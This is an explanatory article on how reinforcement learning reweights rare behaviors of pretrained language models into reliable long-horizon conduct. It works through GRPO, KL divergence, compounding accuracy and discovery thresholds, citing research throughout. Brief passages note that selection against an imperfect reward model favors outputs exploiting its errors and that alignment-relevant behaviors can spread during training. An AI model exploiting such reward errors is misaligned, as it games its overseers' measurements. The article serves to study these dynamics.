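# How reinforcement learning can turn rare behaviors of a pretrained model into new long-horizon conduct

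## What reinforcement learning changes in a pretrained model, and the argument that it can add nothing new

A large language model is a neural network first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training raises the probability of whatever the high-scoring attempts contained. Developers use it to make models better at mathematics, programming and long tasks that involve software tools. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches abilities the pretrained model lacked or makes the model do reliably what it already did occasionally. If it only makes existing behavior more reliable, it can seem to follow that the model always stays close to the human text it was pretrained on.

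### Policies and trajectories

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a sampling procedure draws one. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible next action a probability, based on what has happened so far. For language models, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action as the choice of the next token, and the horizon as the maximum number of tokens the model may write. The base model is the policy after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning.

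A trajectory is one whole run, with every token, tool call and observation from the prompt to the end of the task. When the model only writes text, the trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. When the model acts on something outside itself, the replies enter the product too:

P(trajectory) = π(a₁ | h₁) · E(o₁ | h₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · E(o₂ | h₂, a₂) · …

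Here h is the history so far, a is the model's action, o is the environment's response, π is the policy and E is the environment, such as a compiler, a website or a human user. Training changes only the π factors. These products can have many factors. Clay and colleagues put a multi-turn conversation at 10,000 actions or more, compared with 250 to 3,000 in the best-known earlier successes of reinforcement learning.

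### One training update

An outcome reward scores only the end result of a trajectory, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. When a program checks the result, by comparing the answer with a key or running code against tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a procedure that replaces the reward model of earlier methods, a second network that scores outputs, with a verification function.

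*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero, applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions.

Suppose that two of the 16 attempts at one question are correct, and leave aside the extra reward R1-Zero received for proper formatting. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, 0.125, from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.33. This gives each correct attempt an "advantage" of about +2.65 and each wrong one an advantage of about −0.38. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to make the tokens of the correct attempts somewhat more probable in their contexts and the tokens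 of the wrong attempts somewhat less probable. A clipping rule limits how much a single round can gain by moving a probability far from its old value. During training, R1-Zero produced a new batch of attempts after every 16 updates. Over 10,400 updates, its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

All tokens of an attempt share one advantage, so a verbal habit or a false start in a correct attempt gets the same credit as the decisive step. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that question. New attempts are sampled from the current model, so the behaviors that can turn up late in a run depend directly on that model and only indirectly on the base model.

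### Reweighting, and how to measure it

Reweighting multiplies the probability of each trajectory that the base model could already produce by a weight. This weight is the trajectory's likelihood ratio, its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the base model. Both models act in the same environment, so the environment's probabilities cancel, leaving a product of one ratio per action. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over trajectories from the trained model, and it measures how far that model has moved from the base model.

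Many training set-ups subtract a multiple β of the KL divergence from the reward, to hold the model near a reference version of itself. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy for this objective is an exact reweighting of the reference model:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Take a base model that solves some problem once in 1,000 attempts, a reward of 1 for success, and β = 0.1. Successful trajectories get a weight of e¹⁰, about 22,000, before the division by Z. Afterwards they hold about 96% of the probability. Each successful trajectory has a likelihood ratio of about 957, and the KL divergence is about 6.4 (in natural logarithms). Two correct solutions that stood at three to one before training still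 stand at three to one. Nothing has happened except reweighting, and a model that nearly always failed now nearly always succeeds.

Real training departs from this ideal. Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the best-scoring sequences, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations drop it. R1-Zero's training kept a small penalty (β = 0.001) but replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 updates, so for most of the run the penalty measured distance from a recent version of the policy rather than from the base model. A network also cannot set the probability of each trajectory separately, because all trajectories depend on the same parameters. An update that makes one trajectory more likely changes the probabilities of others, including responses to prompts that never came up in training.

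"Reweighting" also has a looser meaning. If two models both give every trajectory some probability, we can divide each trajectory's new probability by its old one and call the result a weight. Any change to the model then counts as reweighting, so the term doesn't tell us how large the weights are or why each trajectory received its weight.

To find out what a base model can already do, researchers sample from it many times and measure pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem has probability s of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. The base model in the example above, with s = 0.001, has a 63% chance of solving its problem within 1,000 attempts and a 98% chance within 4,096.

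### The argument

The case that reinforcement learning can add nothing new, carried through to its conclusion about conduct, has four steps.

1. Training only changes the probabilities that the model gives to trajectories.
2. Whatever the trained model does therefore had some probability before, so the base model could already do it.
3. So nothing the trained model does is new.
4. So its conduct is shallow, a more reliable version of old habits, or it is as safe as the text of pretraining.

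People who accept one of these steps often reject another. Clay and colleagues accept step 1 for training with a KL penalty, which they say redistributes probability within the pretrained distribution, but they reject step 3 because of their own experiments. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) defend a qualified form of steps 2 and 3 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They conclude from pass@k comparisons that the reasoning paths of current RLVR models already occur in samples from the base models. They limit this conclusion to current methods, think that better exploration or multi-turn interaction might change it, and infer nothing about safety. DeepSeek's researchers take the opposite view on step 3 and credit reinforcement learning with the growth of self-reflection and verification in R1-Zero.

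Fewer writers defend the step to safety. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, argues that imitation of human text supplies most of what models can do, but he expects reinforcement learning to dilute the niceness that comes with it. One commenter on his essay would be "somewhat comforted" if someone demonstrated that 99% of a model's goals and capabilities come from pretraining, but then explains why the evidence supports something much weaker. None of these writers accepts all four steps.

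### Why "the base model could already do it" is true but empty

Step 2 holds for nearly every language model, regardless of skill, because of how the model computes probabilities. The last layer of the network gives each token a score, which can be any finite number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Since e to any finite power is greater than zero, every token has a nonzero probability at every point. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that the same is therefore true of every finite sequence that the generation rules permit.

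An untrained network also gives every possible answer a positive probability. If its parameters are random, its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and it spreads its probability about evenly, a particular proof of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about one in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. Yue and colleagues concede that even uniform draws from the vocabulary would produce a correct line of reasoning, given an astronomically large number of samples. If a positive probability meant that a model already had an ability, then pretraining would have added nothing new either.

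The step also gives no assurance of safety. A base model gives positive probability to every sequence of destructive commands, so a promise that the trained model will do only what the base model "could" do excludes none of them.

Step 2 can be false if read strictly, because many systems truncate the distribution when they sample. Yue and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. A trajectory that needs a discarded token then has probability zero until training raises that token above the cutoff. But changing the sampling setting removes this kind of novelty.

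### Three senses of "new"

Step 3 changes its meaning with the word "new", which has at least three senses here. The sections below keep them apart.

A behavior could be called new if it had zero probability before training. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so without truncation, no behavior of a language model is new in this sense. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) treat zero probability as a limiting case in which reweighting cannot make a behavior more likely. They call strict mathematical support, meaning whether a behavior has nonzero probability, too weak a test for claims about capability.

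A behavior may instead be new because it lay outside practical reach, the set of trajectories that a model produces often enough to appear within a stated number of samples. Li and Liu's paper centers on a similar idea, "accessible support", meaning the behaviors a model can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. They call training capability elicitation if it reweights behaviors inside the accessible support, and capability creation if it changes the support. They picture the base model's distribution as a landscape. Ordinary sampling finds the behaviors in its basins, but only repeated sampling finds those in its tails. Making a tail behavior more likely can raise benchmark scores sharply and still be elicitation. Other behaviors sit behind barriers, because reaching them requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps.

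Practical reach has no fixed boundary. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), which measures something similar under the name "effective full-solution support", notes that finite sampling cannot distinguish zero probability from a very small one. A model with a 0.3% success rate has about a 5% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. A claim that some behavior was out of reach therefore means little unless it includes the number of samples and the sampling settings.

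Training on an outcome reward can find only behavior within the model's reach. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing one exact line of film dialogue. A model that began with a probability of about 3.5% made no progress for some 40 updates, then learned to produce the line. A smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned. When they gave partial credit for outputs that came closer to the line, training could teach behavior with negligible probability in the base model. This blurs the contrast between elicitation and creation. Li and Liu list rewards for intermediate steps among the ways to cross a barrier, and each stage of the crossing reweights outputs that the current policy already produces. A long enough series of elicitations can therefore end in a capability that counts, by their definition, as created.

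The remaining sense concerns the kind of strategy, regardless of its frequency. Qu separates amplification, where complete solutions already appear in samples, from composition, where the model can carry out each skill alone but almost never combines them. A solution that appears once in 100,000 attempts is still a case for amplification, though a much harder one than a solution that appears once in five. Byrnes observes that training might turn a long task from practically impossible to routine just by making each familiar step more reliable, but he would not call the result a genuinely new solution pathway. Self-reflection in R1-Zero is harder to classify. DeepSeek's researchers describe a distinct change in reasoning during training, with a sudden rise in the word "wait". But Yue and colleagues found reflective passages in correct solutions that they picked from 2,048 samples of a different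 base model that had no reinforcement learning, so reflection of that sort can evidently come from pretraining alone.

Step 4 relies mostly on this last sense. Human text helps predict a trained model's conduct only to the extent that the model uses the kinds of strategies found in the text, in circumstances where people use them. Pass@k measures which problems a model can solve within k attempts. A trained model can solve no problems beyond those the base model could solve, yet follow nearly every time a strategy that used to appear once in 1,000 runs.

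## How small changes at each step multiply over a long task

Training can turn a strategy that almost never works into one that usually works without making any single decision even twice as likely. Suppose a task has 20 decisions, each with one correct option, and any mistake ruins the run. A base model that gets each decision right half the time completes the task about once in a million runs (0.5²⁰). If training raises the chance of a correct decision to 98%, the model completes about 67% of its runs (0.98²⁰). Each correct decision is then 1.96 times as likely as before, and the whole successful run is about 700,000 times as likely (1.96²⁰).

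| Decisions needed | Success at 50% each | Success at 98% each | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% | 1.96 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 90% | 29 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% | 840 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 67% | 700,000 |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 45% | 490 billion |

Tests of single decisions would show an improvement from 50% to 98% between the two models. Someone who ran the base model 1,000 times on the 20-decision task would probably conclude that it cannot do the task, since the chance of seeing even one success in those runs is only about 0.1%.

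The gap widens if the base model starts lower. With a 10% chance of getting each of 20 decisions right, it succeeds about once in 10²⁰ runs, while a trained model at 95% per decision succeeds in 36% of them. Even at a billion runs per second, the base model would take about 3,000 years on average to succeed once. An outcome reward for the full task could not produce this improvement alone, because the base model would almost never receive it. Training has to raise the per-decision probabilities on other tasks, such as shorter ones that require the same decisions.

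### How divergence adds up along a run

Taking logarithms turns the product of ratios into a sum. In the successful trajectory above, each decision contributes ln 1.96, about 0.67 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and all 20 contribute 13.5. KL divergence averages this sum over all the trained model's trajectories, including its failures, and obeys a chain rule:

KL(trajectory) = E[KL₁(h₁)] + E[KL₂(h₂)] + … + E[KL_T(h_T)]

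Here KLₜ(hₜ) compares the two models' probabilities for the next action after history hₜ, and E averages over the histories that the trained model reaches at step t. In the 20-decision example, if the model continues after a mistake, each decision contributes about 0.60 nats, and the total for the run is 11.9 nats.

Much smaller changes add up to more over longer runs. Shifting an even choice between two options to about 66–34 produces a divergence of 0.05 nats, which adds up to 50 nats over a thousand such decisions. A typical run of the trained model is then around e⁵⁰ (5 × 10²¹) times as likely under the trained model as under the base model. An observer who knew both models' probabilities could almost always tell which model produced a whole run, though a single decision would give them almost no evidence. So a model can stay close to the base model at every token and still produce runs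 of a kind that the base model practically never produces.

The same total can come from many small changes or a few large ones. Twenty-five decisions whose probability rises from 10% to 95%, at about 2 nats each, also add up to 50 nats if the other 975 stay exactly as they were. The total also doesn't distinguish trivial changes from important ones, because a new preference between two synonyms adds nats in the same way as a new preference between two plans.

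*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the chain rule to bound how far apart two nearly identical copies of a model can drift. One copy generates attempts during training and the other learns from them, and they differ slightly, for instance because they run on different software. If the divergence never exceeds 0.0001 nats at any token, the bound on the difference between their distributions over contexts still reaches 0.45 after 4,096 tokens, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. At 0.05 nats per decision, the bound reaches 1 after 40 decisions. The actual drift may be much smaller than the bound, but beyond that point, closeness at each step no longer guarantees any resemblance between whole runs.

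### Situations the base model seldom entered

The chain rule averages over the histories that the trained model reaches, which can differ greatly from the base model's when early choices change. Research on imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert's actions, described this problem long before today's language models. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that a learner that makes one mistake may then face observations unlike any in the expert's demonstrations, and so make more mistakes. If the learner errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε instead of Tε. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, Tε is 0.1 mistakes. In an example the paper cites, where each prediction becomes the next input, the same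 values give about 4.7 expected mistakes.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can consult the expert while it learns. The learner has no information about what the expert would do in states it never visited, so its choices there are arbitrary.

Pretraining is also a kind of imitation, with human writers as the experts. A base model might usually give up on a programming task after a few failed commands. If training makes it persist, it may reach the 300th command of a session, a situation that few documents describe. It has to extrapolate its behavior there from more familiar text, and few people will have observed that behavior because the base model seldom got that far.

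The comparison with imitation learning has limits. Almost every long text is new to a language model, and pretrained models continue most new texts sensibly, so an unfamiliar context need not lead to arbitrary behavior. Reinforcement learning also trains the model in the situations that its own choices lead to. In Ross and colleagues' similar remedy, the learner acts, the expert says what to do in the resulting situations, and those answers are added to the training data. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of an expert, so training corrects behavior that lowers the score in these situations and leaves other behavior there largely to extrapolation.

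Runs of the same coding agent can diverge widely after a small early difference. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Two runs of the same agent on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. In one pair, the model wrote 93 identical tokens of reasoning, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem. This pair doesn't prove that the wording decided the outcome, since later choices varied too. But the same agent often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only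 15.5% in all five.

The total divergence can also be small when behavior has changed a lot in a rare situation, as Li and colleagues prove with a simple case. Suppose two policies differ by 1 nat in one context, which occurs with probability p, and agree everywhere else. Their total divergence is p, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. If someone later uses the model where that context is common, the low average won't reflect how much its behavior has changed there.

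### A controlled test of long execution

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same two assumptions as the 20-decision example: every step has the same independent chance of success, and the model never repairs a mistake. If the accuracy per step is p, a model completes a task with probability s up to a length of

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 34-step task without an error. With 99% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, and with 99.9%, 693 steps. When accuracy is close to 100%, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete with the same chance of success.

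To see how real models compare, they designed a task that required neither planning nor outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models handled the first turn almost perfectly. But when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, the accuracy of the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

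Accuracy per turn declined during the run, so the constant-accuracy assumption failed. Longer contexts explained part of the decline. The rest came from self-conditioning, which is Sinha and colleagues' term for models making more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the context. They demonstrated this by editing the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors they inserted, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. Very large models performed well after 100 turns of correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

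Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which reinforcement learning had trained to reason before answering, kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Training may have weakened their tendency to match the text that came before. But their history also left out their earlier reasoning, and hiding old turns from ordinary models reduced self-conditioning too. So we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

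Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions models could perform within a single turn at 80% accuracy or better. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet's to about one in 2,000, so both would look perfect on a short test.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that adding numbers leaves out most of what makes real tasks hard. They reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) examines families of agent tasks that require more and more steps. It also describes small error rates compounding into near-systematic failure, but stresses that behavior over long tasks depends on the domain, which makes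 a single breaking point hard to define.

### When decisions depend on one another, and when errors can be undone

Average accuracy per decision can greatly understate how often a model completes a long task if its correct decisions are concentrated in a few runs. Suppose the base model works carefully in 1% of its runs, with 98% accuracy per decision, and gets half its decisions right in the others. Its average accuracy is still about 50%, but it completes a 20-decision task about once in 150 runs, rather than the once in a million expected if every decision had a 50% chance of being right. Training can therefore realistically find the careful strategy, and only has to make the model use it in every run to multiply the success rate by about 100.

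Results from real agents do not establish whether the risk of failure rises, falls or stays constant during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that one set of results roughly fitted a constant risk of failure per minute of the time a human would need. Under a constant risk, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. In 2026 Ord concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of success against task length are not enough to tell whether it does. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be the easy ones, and the risk will seem to fall even if it is constant within every task. Zhao instead compares repeated runs of the same task. For five frontier models in one release of the data, this comparison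 is evidence against a constant or falling risk, but only under assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. The risk could be rising within tasks, or human time could be a poor measure of their difficulty.

The odds also change if the model can repair its mistakes. If the base model in the 20-decision example fixes half of its mistakes before they do damage, each decision effectively succeeds 75% of the time, and the model completes the task about once in 315 runs. With the same rate of repair, the trained model completes it 82% of the time, so training improves the completion rate by a factor of about 260 instead of 700,000. Ross and colleagues similarly show that the total loss from mistakes need not grow faster than linearly with task length when the expert could recover from each mistake within a few steps and the learner's error rate stays low in the situations it actually reaches.

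Whether language models can repair their mistakes depends a good deal on the help they get. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-horizon agents, reports that models do not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback. In one comparison it describes, the older GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raised agents' success rates by saving checkpoints of the conversation and the environment, so that an agent could return to an earlier state and try again with information from the failed attempt. Training can also make models better at repairing mistakes. A model that still gets half its decisions wrong, but fixes 90% of those mistakes, completes 36% of its runs.

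Many tokens in a long run hardly affect the result. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B token by token. The two versions gave nearly identical probabilities at more than 98% of positions with one training method and more than 83% with a less restrictive one. The team then had the base model write solutions to AIME 2024 problems, replacing its token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed strongly. With the more restrictive method, replacing about 38 tokens per solution raised accuracy from 8% to more than 25%, roughly the trained model's own level. Substituting about 29 base-model tokens per solution while the trained model wrote lowered its accuracy to 8%, although most of those tokens looked reasonable in context.

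This supports the amplification view. At the points of strong disagreement, the trained model's preferred token was usually among the base model's top three. Accuracy roughly tripled, far less than the factor of 700,000 in the 20-decision example, presumably because a mathematics problem has many routes to the right answer and that example allows only one. Still, in most attempts the base model did not find the better route by itself, and the trained model had to supply the right token at dozens of points.

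### Whether greater reliability counts as something new

Byrnes gives the case of 20 steps whose success rates each rise from 10% to 95% as an example of greater reliability without a new solution pathway. In a debate about Yue and colleagues' paper, one commenter added that a method that only makes occasional single-step successes dependable must soon reach a limit. That limit may be exponentially higher for long tasks than for single steps, but the abilities within it may still not be very impressive.

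Byrnes is right if "new" refers to the kind of strategy, because the trained model takes the same 20 steps in the same order. A successful run was also possible before training, but at a rate of one in 10²⁰, no practical amount of sampling would be expected to produce one. A developer who wants to know which tasks the model will complete cannot treat that rate and 36% as the same ability.

A run that is rare under the base model can still be ordinary by human standards. People complete 20-step tasks every day, so a successful run may resemble human work more closely than the base model's usual failures do. Human precedent may be less useful for predicting what the model does after those 20 steps, if its success takes it into situations that people seldom write about.

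The least likely necessary step limits what a model can complete more than the task's length does. According to the horizon formula, the length a model can manage grows without limit as its accuracy approaches 100%. But if 19 steps each succeed 98% of the time and the one remaining step has a probability of one in a billion, the model completes the task about once in 1.5 billion runs. Perfecting the other 19 steps would improve this only to once in a billion.

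Another comment in the same debate argued that we should expect such steps because reinforcement learning can only select among the computations that pretraining produced. For example, a network that has learned arithmetic assigns some tiny probability to answering a sum with the name of an animal, but no calculation it has learned leads to that answer. One reply was that earlier rounds of training may turn a step that was hopeless for the base model into one that is merely rare, and later rounds can reinforce it once it appears in a successful attempt.

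## How training makes a rare behavior dominant

A base model may take a useful step once in 1,000 attempts and another once in a million. Making the second step common can take twice as much training as the first or 1,000 times as much, depending on how the algorithm changes a step's probability after a success.

Suppose that at some point in a task a model either uses a particular behavior, with probability p, or does something else. The behavior earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The behavior's progress is easiest to follow in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are about −13.8 at one in a million, −6.9 at one in 1,000 and 0 at 50%. With two options, the log-odds under softmax equal the behavior's score minus the alternative's, so an update changes the log-odds by as much as it changes that difference.

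### Three update rules

Plain policy gradient, also called REINFORCE, moves each score in proportion to its effect on the average reward. The average reward here is p, and a tiny increase in the behavior's score raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase. Each update therefore adds c · p(1 − p) to the log-odds, where c depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow while p is small because only attempts that contain the behavior push its score up, and there are few of them.

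GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) when the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Growth per update becomes c · √(p(1 − p)). Each success gets more weight when successes are rarer, which partly makes up for how few there are.

Under a third rule, each update adds the same amount, c, however rare the behavior is. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) gives the formula for natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the scores. With two options, it produces this constant growth, as does the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which a type's share of the population grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives similar equations for RLVR.

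To compare the rules, set c so that each adds 0.05 to the log-odds when the behavior stands at 50%. Treating training as a smooth process then gives these times to reach 50%:

| Rule | Growth per update | From 1 in 1,000 | From 1 in 1,000,000 | Rarer behavior takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 0.05 | 138 updates | 276 updates | 2 times as long |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.1 · √(p(1 − p)) | 632 updates | 20,000 updates | 32 times as long |
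| Plain policy gradient | 0.2 · p(1 − p) | 5,060 updates | 5 million updates | about 1,000 times as long |

For small starting probabilities p₀, the time grows with ln(1/p₀) under constant growth, with 1/√p₀ under GRPO and with 1/p₀ under plain policy gradient.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe the same differences in terms of what each algorithm maximizes. Plain policy gradient maximizes p, and GRPO maximizes approximately the arcsine of √p. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation maximizes something close to the log-odds. All three quantities rise with p, so the best policy for a single question is the same. The choice of algorithm affects how soon the model reaches that policy, which matters because a training run has a limited number of updates.

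Growth under plain policy gradient also looks abrupt. The more common behavior needs 5,060 updates to reach 50%. About 4,520 of them raise it from 0.1% to 1%, and only the last 540 raise it from 1% to 50%. Someone who occasionally tested the model with a few dozen samples would not see the behavior for most of the run, and then it would look like a new ability. The learning curve in Clay and colleagues' film-dialogue experiment had a similar shape.

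Group size limits the advantage GRPO can give a rare success. If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is √15, about 3.9, the maximum for that group size. The idealized rule would give a one-in-a-million success an advantage of about 1,000. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups implies that when p is far below one in 16, GRPO behaves like plain policy gradient with a learning rate about 3.9 times higher. On the scale of the table, the one-in-a-million behavior would then need about 2.6 million updates instead of 20,000.

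### The discovery threshold

The smooth equations describe an average over many possible runs. In any actual run, a behavior the model never samples earns no reward, and its probability changes only as a side effect of other updates. With 4,096 attempts per update, a one-in-a-million behavior takes about 244 updates on average to appear, and there is a 37% chance that it still hasn't appeared by then. A one-in-1,000 behavior appears about four times per update on average.

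Constant growth is therefore unrealistic for very rare behaviors, unless practice on other tasks also raises them. If a behavior appears once in 244 updates, that appearance would have to add about 12 to its log-odds for the average gain to be 0.05 per update. This would raise its probability from one in a million to about 17%, and training algorithms limit the size of each update partly to prevent such jumps.

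Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured the threshold in a setting where they controlled how rare the useful behavior was. Their models played short text puzzles, such as opening a locked chest with a key or a hammer. The key normally works four times in five. In a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. One failure with the key is probably bad luck, but after two failures the hammer is the better choice.

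Researchers pretrained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player, varying how often the player switched tools early enough. They then trained the models with a simple form of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually for 200 updates of 512 attempts each. When the player had switched in one of 23 decisions after two failures, nine of ten runs with small groups learned to switch. When it had switched in at most one of 232, none of 90 runs learned to. In those runs, reinforcement learning cut the probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because the models kept earning rewards with the original tool, a key.

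Near the boundary, the results were close to all or nothing. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the rules, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some but not all. The best predictor of the outcome was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, which they calculated from the base model before training. When they expected about 10 such groups over a run, one run in ten learned the switch. The share rose to half at about 35 groups and to nine in ten at about 80.

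The total number of successful attempts was a worse predictor, because a second success in the same group adds little. With the same total number of attempts, nine of ten runs learned the switch with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. Showing the same problems repeatedly helped, since each repetition creates another group. Restarting from the base model hurt, because it discarded any progress the run had made toward its first successes. When the attempts were split across eight restarts, only three of ten seeds learned the switch in any restart, compared with nine of ten that trained without interruption.

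More training also helped with the switch shown in only one of 232 decisions, on which every earlier run had failed. With four or eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs succeeded, almost exactly the number predicted from the count. By the same calculation, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for a 50% chance of success.

These experiments support a strict version of the amplification view, since the models learned the switch only where the base model could already produce enough successes. But training reinforced more than the specific actions it had rewarded. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the nine rules, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The model had learned something like "after the usual tool fails, try the other one" from the rules where switching had succeeded. A behavior can thus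 become dominant in situations where the model never sampled it, if successes elsewhere strengthen a skill that also applies there.

The figure of 35 is specific to these puzzles and to models of at most 85 million parameters. Changing the learning rate or the optimizer could double or triple it. Dividing by the standard deviation raised it by about half, even though that division favors rare successes in the two-option model. If the figure carried over, a one-in-a-million behavior would reach even odds after about 8,500 updates of 4,096 attempts. Most useful rare behaviors are probably combinations of several skills rather than single choices like the hammer, and a combination can be far rarer than any of its skills alone.

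### One round of selection and many

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n attempts and a scorer keeps the best, without any training. An output can be chosen only if it is among the n attempts, so its probability rises by a factor of at most n. With n = 8, the chance of a one-in-a-million output rises to at most one in 125,000. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024) derives the exact distribution of the chosen outputs and shows that it reweights the original model's distribution, giving better outputs larger weights.

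The limit changes if the model is retrained to produce the selected distribution and the next round samples from the retrained model. Sessa and colleagues point out that applying best-of-n to a best-of-n distribution is equivalent to best-of-n² from the original. Twenty rounds of best-of-8, each followed by perfect retraining, are equivalent to picking the best of 8²⁰ attempts by the base model, which can make a trajectory up to about 10¹⁸ times as likely.

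The final model still only reweights the base model's outputs, making none more than 8²⁰ times as likely. Drawing 8²⁰ samples from the base model at a million per second would take about 36,000 years. Training in 20 rounds avoids this because each round only requires finding outputs in roughly the best eighth of what the current model writes. Those outputs then become typical, and the next round selects the best eighth of them.

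A factor of 8²⁰ is about 42 nats, less than the 50 nats in the earlier example of a thousand slightly shifted choices. A typical update has a much smaller effect than best-of-8 selection, but training includes many updates. At a constant growth of 0.05 nats per update, it would take about 830 updates to reach 42 nats, and R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400.

The scorer has to distinguish better outputs from worse ones throughout training. If only a complete solution earns a reward and all eight attempts fail, the choice of the "best" is random and the round achieves nothing. Rewarding partial progress or mixing easier and harder tasks can provide the missing differences in score. Without either, a 20-round run stalls at the discovery threshold in its first round. More selection also isn't always better when the scorer is imperfect. Sessa and colleagues, who used a reward model trained on human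 preferences, warn that selecting with a very large n will eventually favor outputs that exploit the model's errors.

### Predicting growth before training starts

If growth depends on how common a behavior is and how well it pays, developers should be able to forecast it from the model they start with. The AI company Reflection tried this while training Beam, a language model with about 500 billion parameters. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the prevalence of behaviors relevant to alignment can change dramatically during reinforcement learning, so measuring the starting model alone is not enough. Reflection's equation for the log-odds L of a behavior is

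dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where π is the share of attempts that contain the behavior, and κη is a single constant for the training recipe. The term g is the behavior's selective advantage: how far its average reward lies above that of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group. Behaviors with positive g spread, those with negative g decline, and those with g near zero stay at about their starting frequency.

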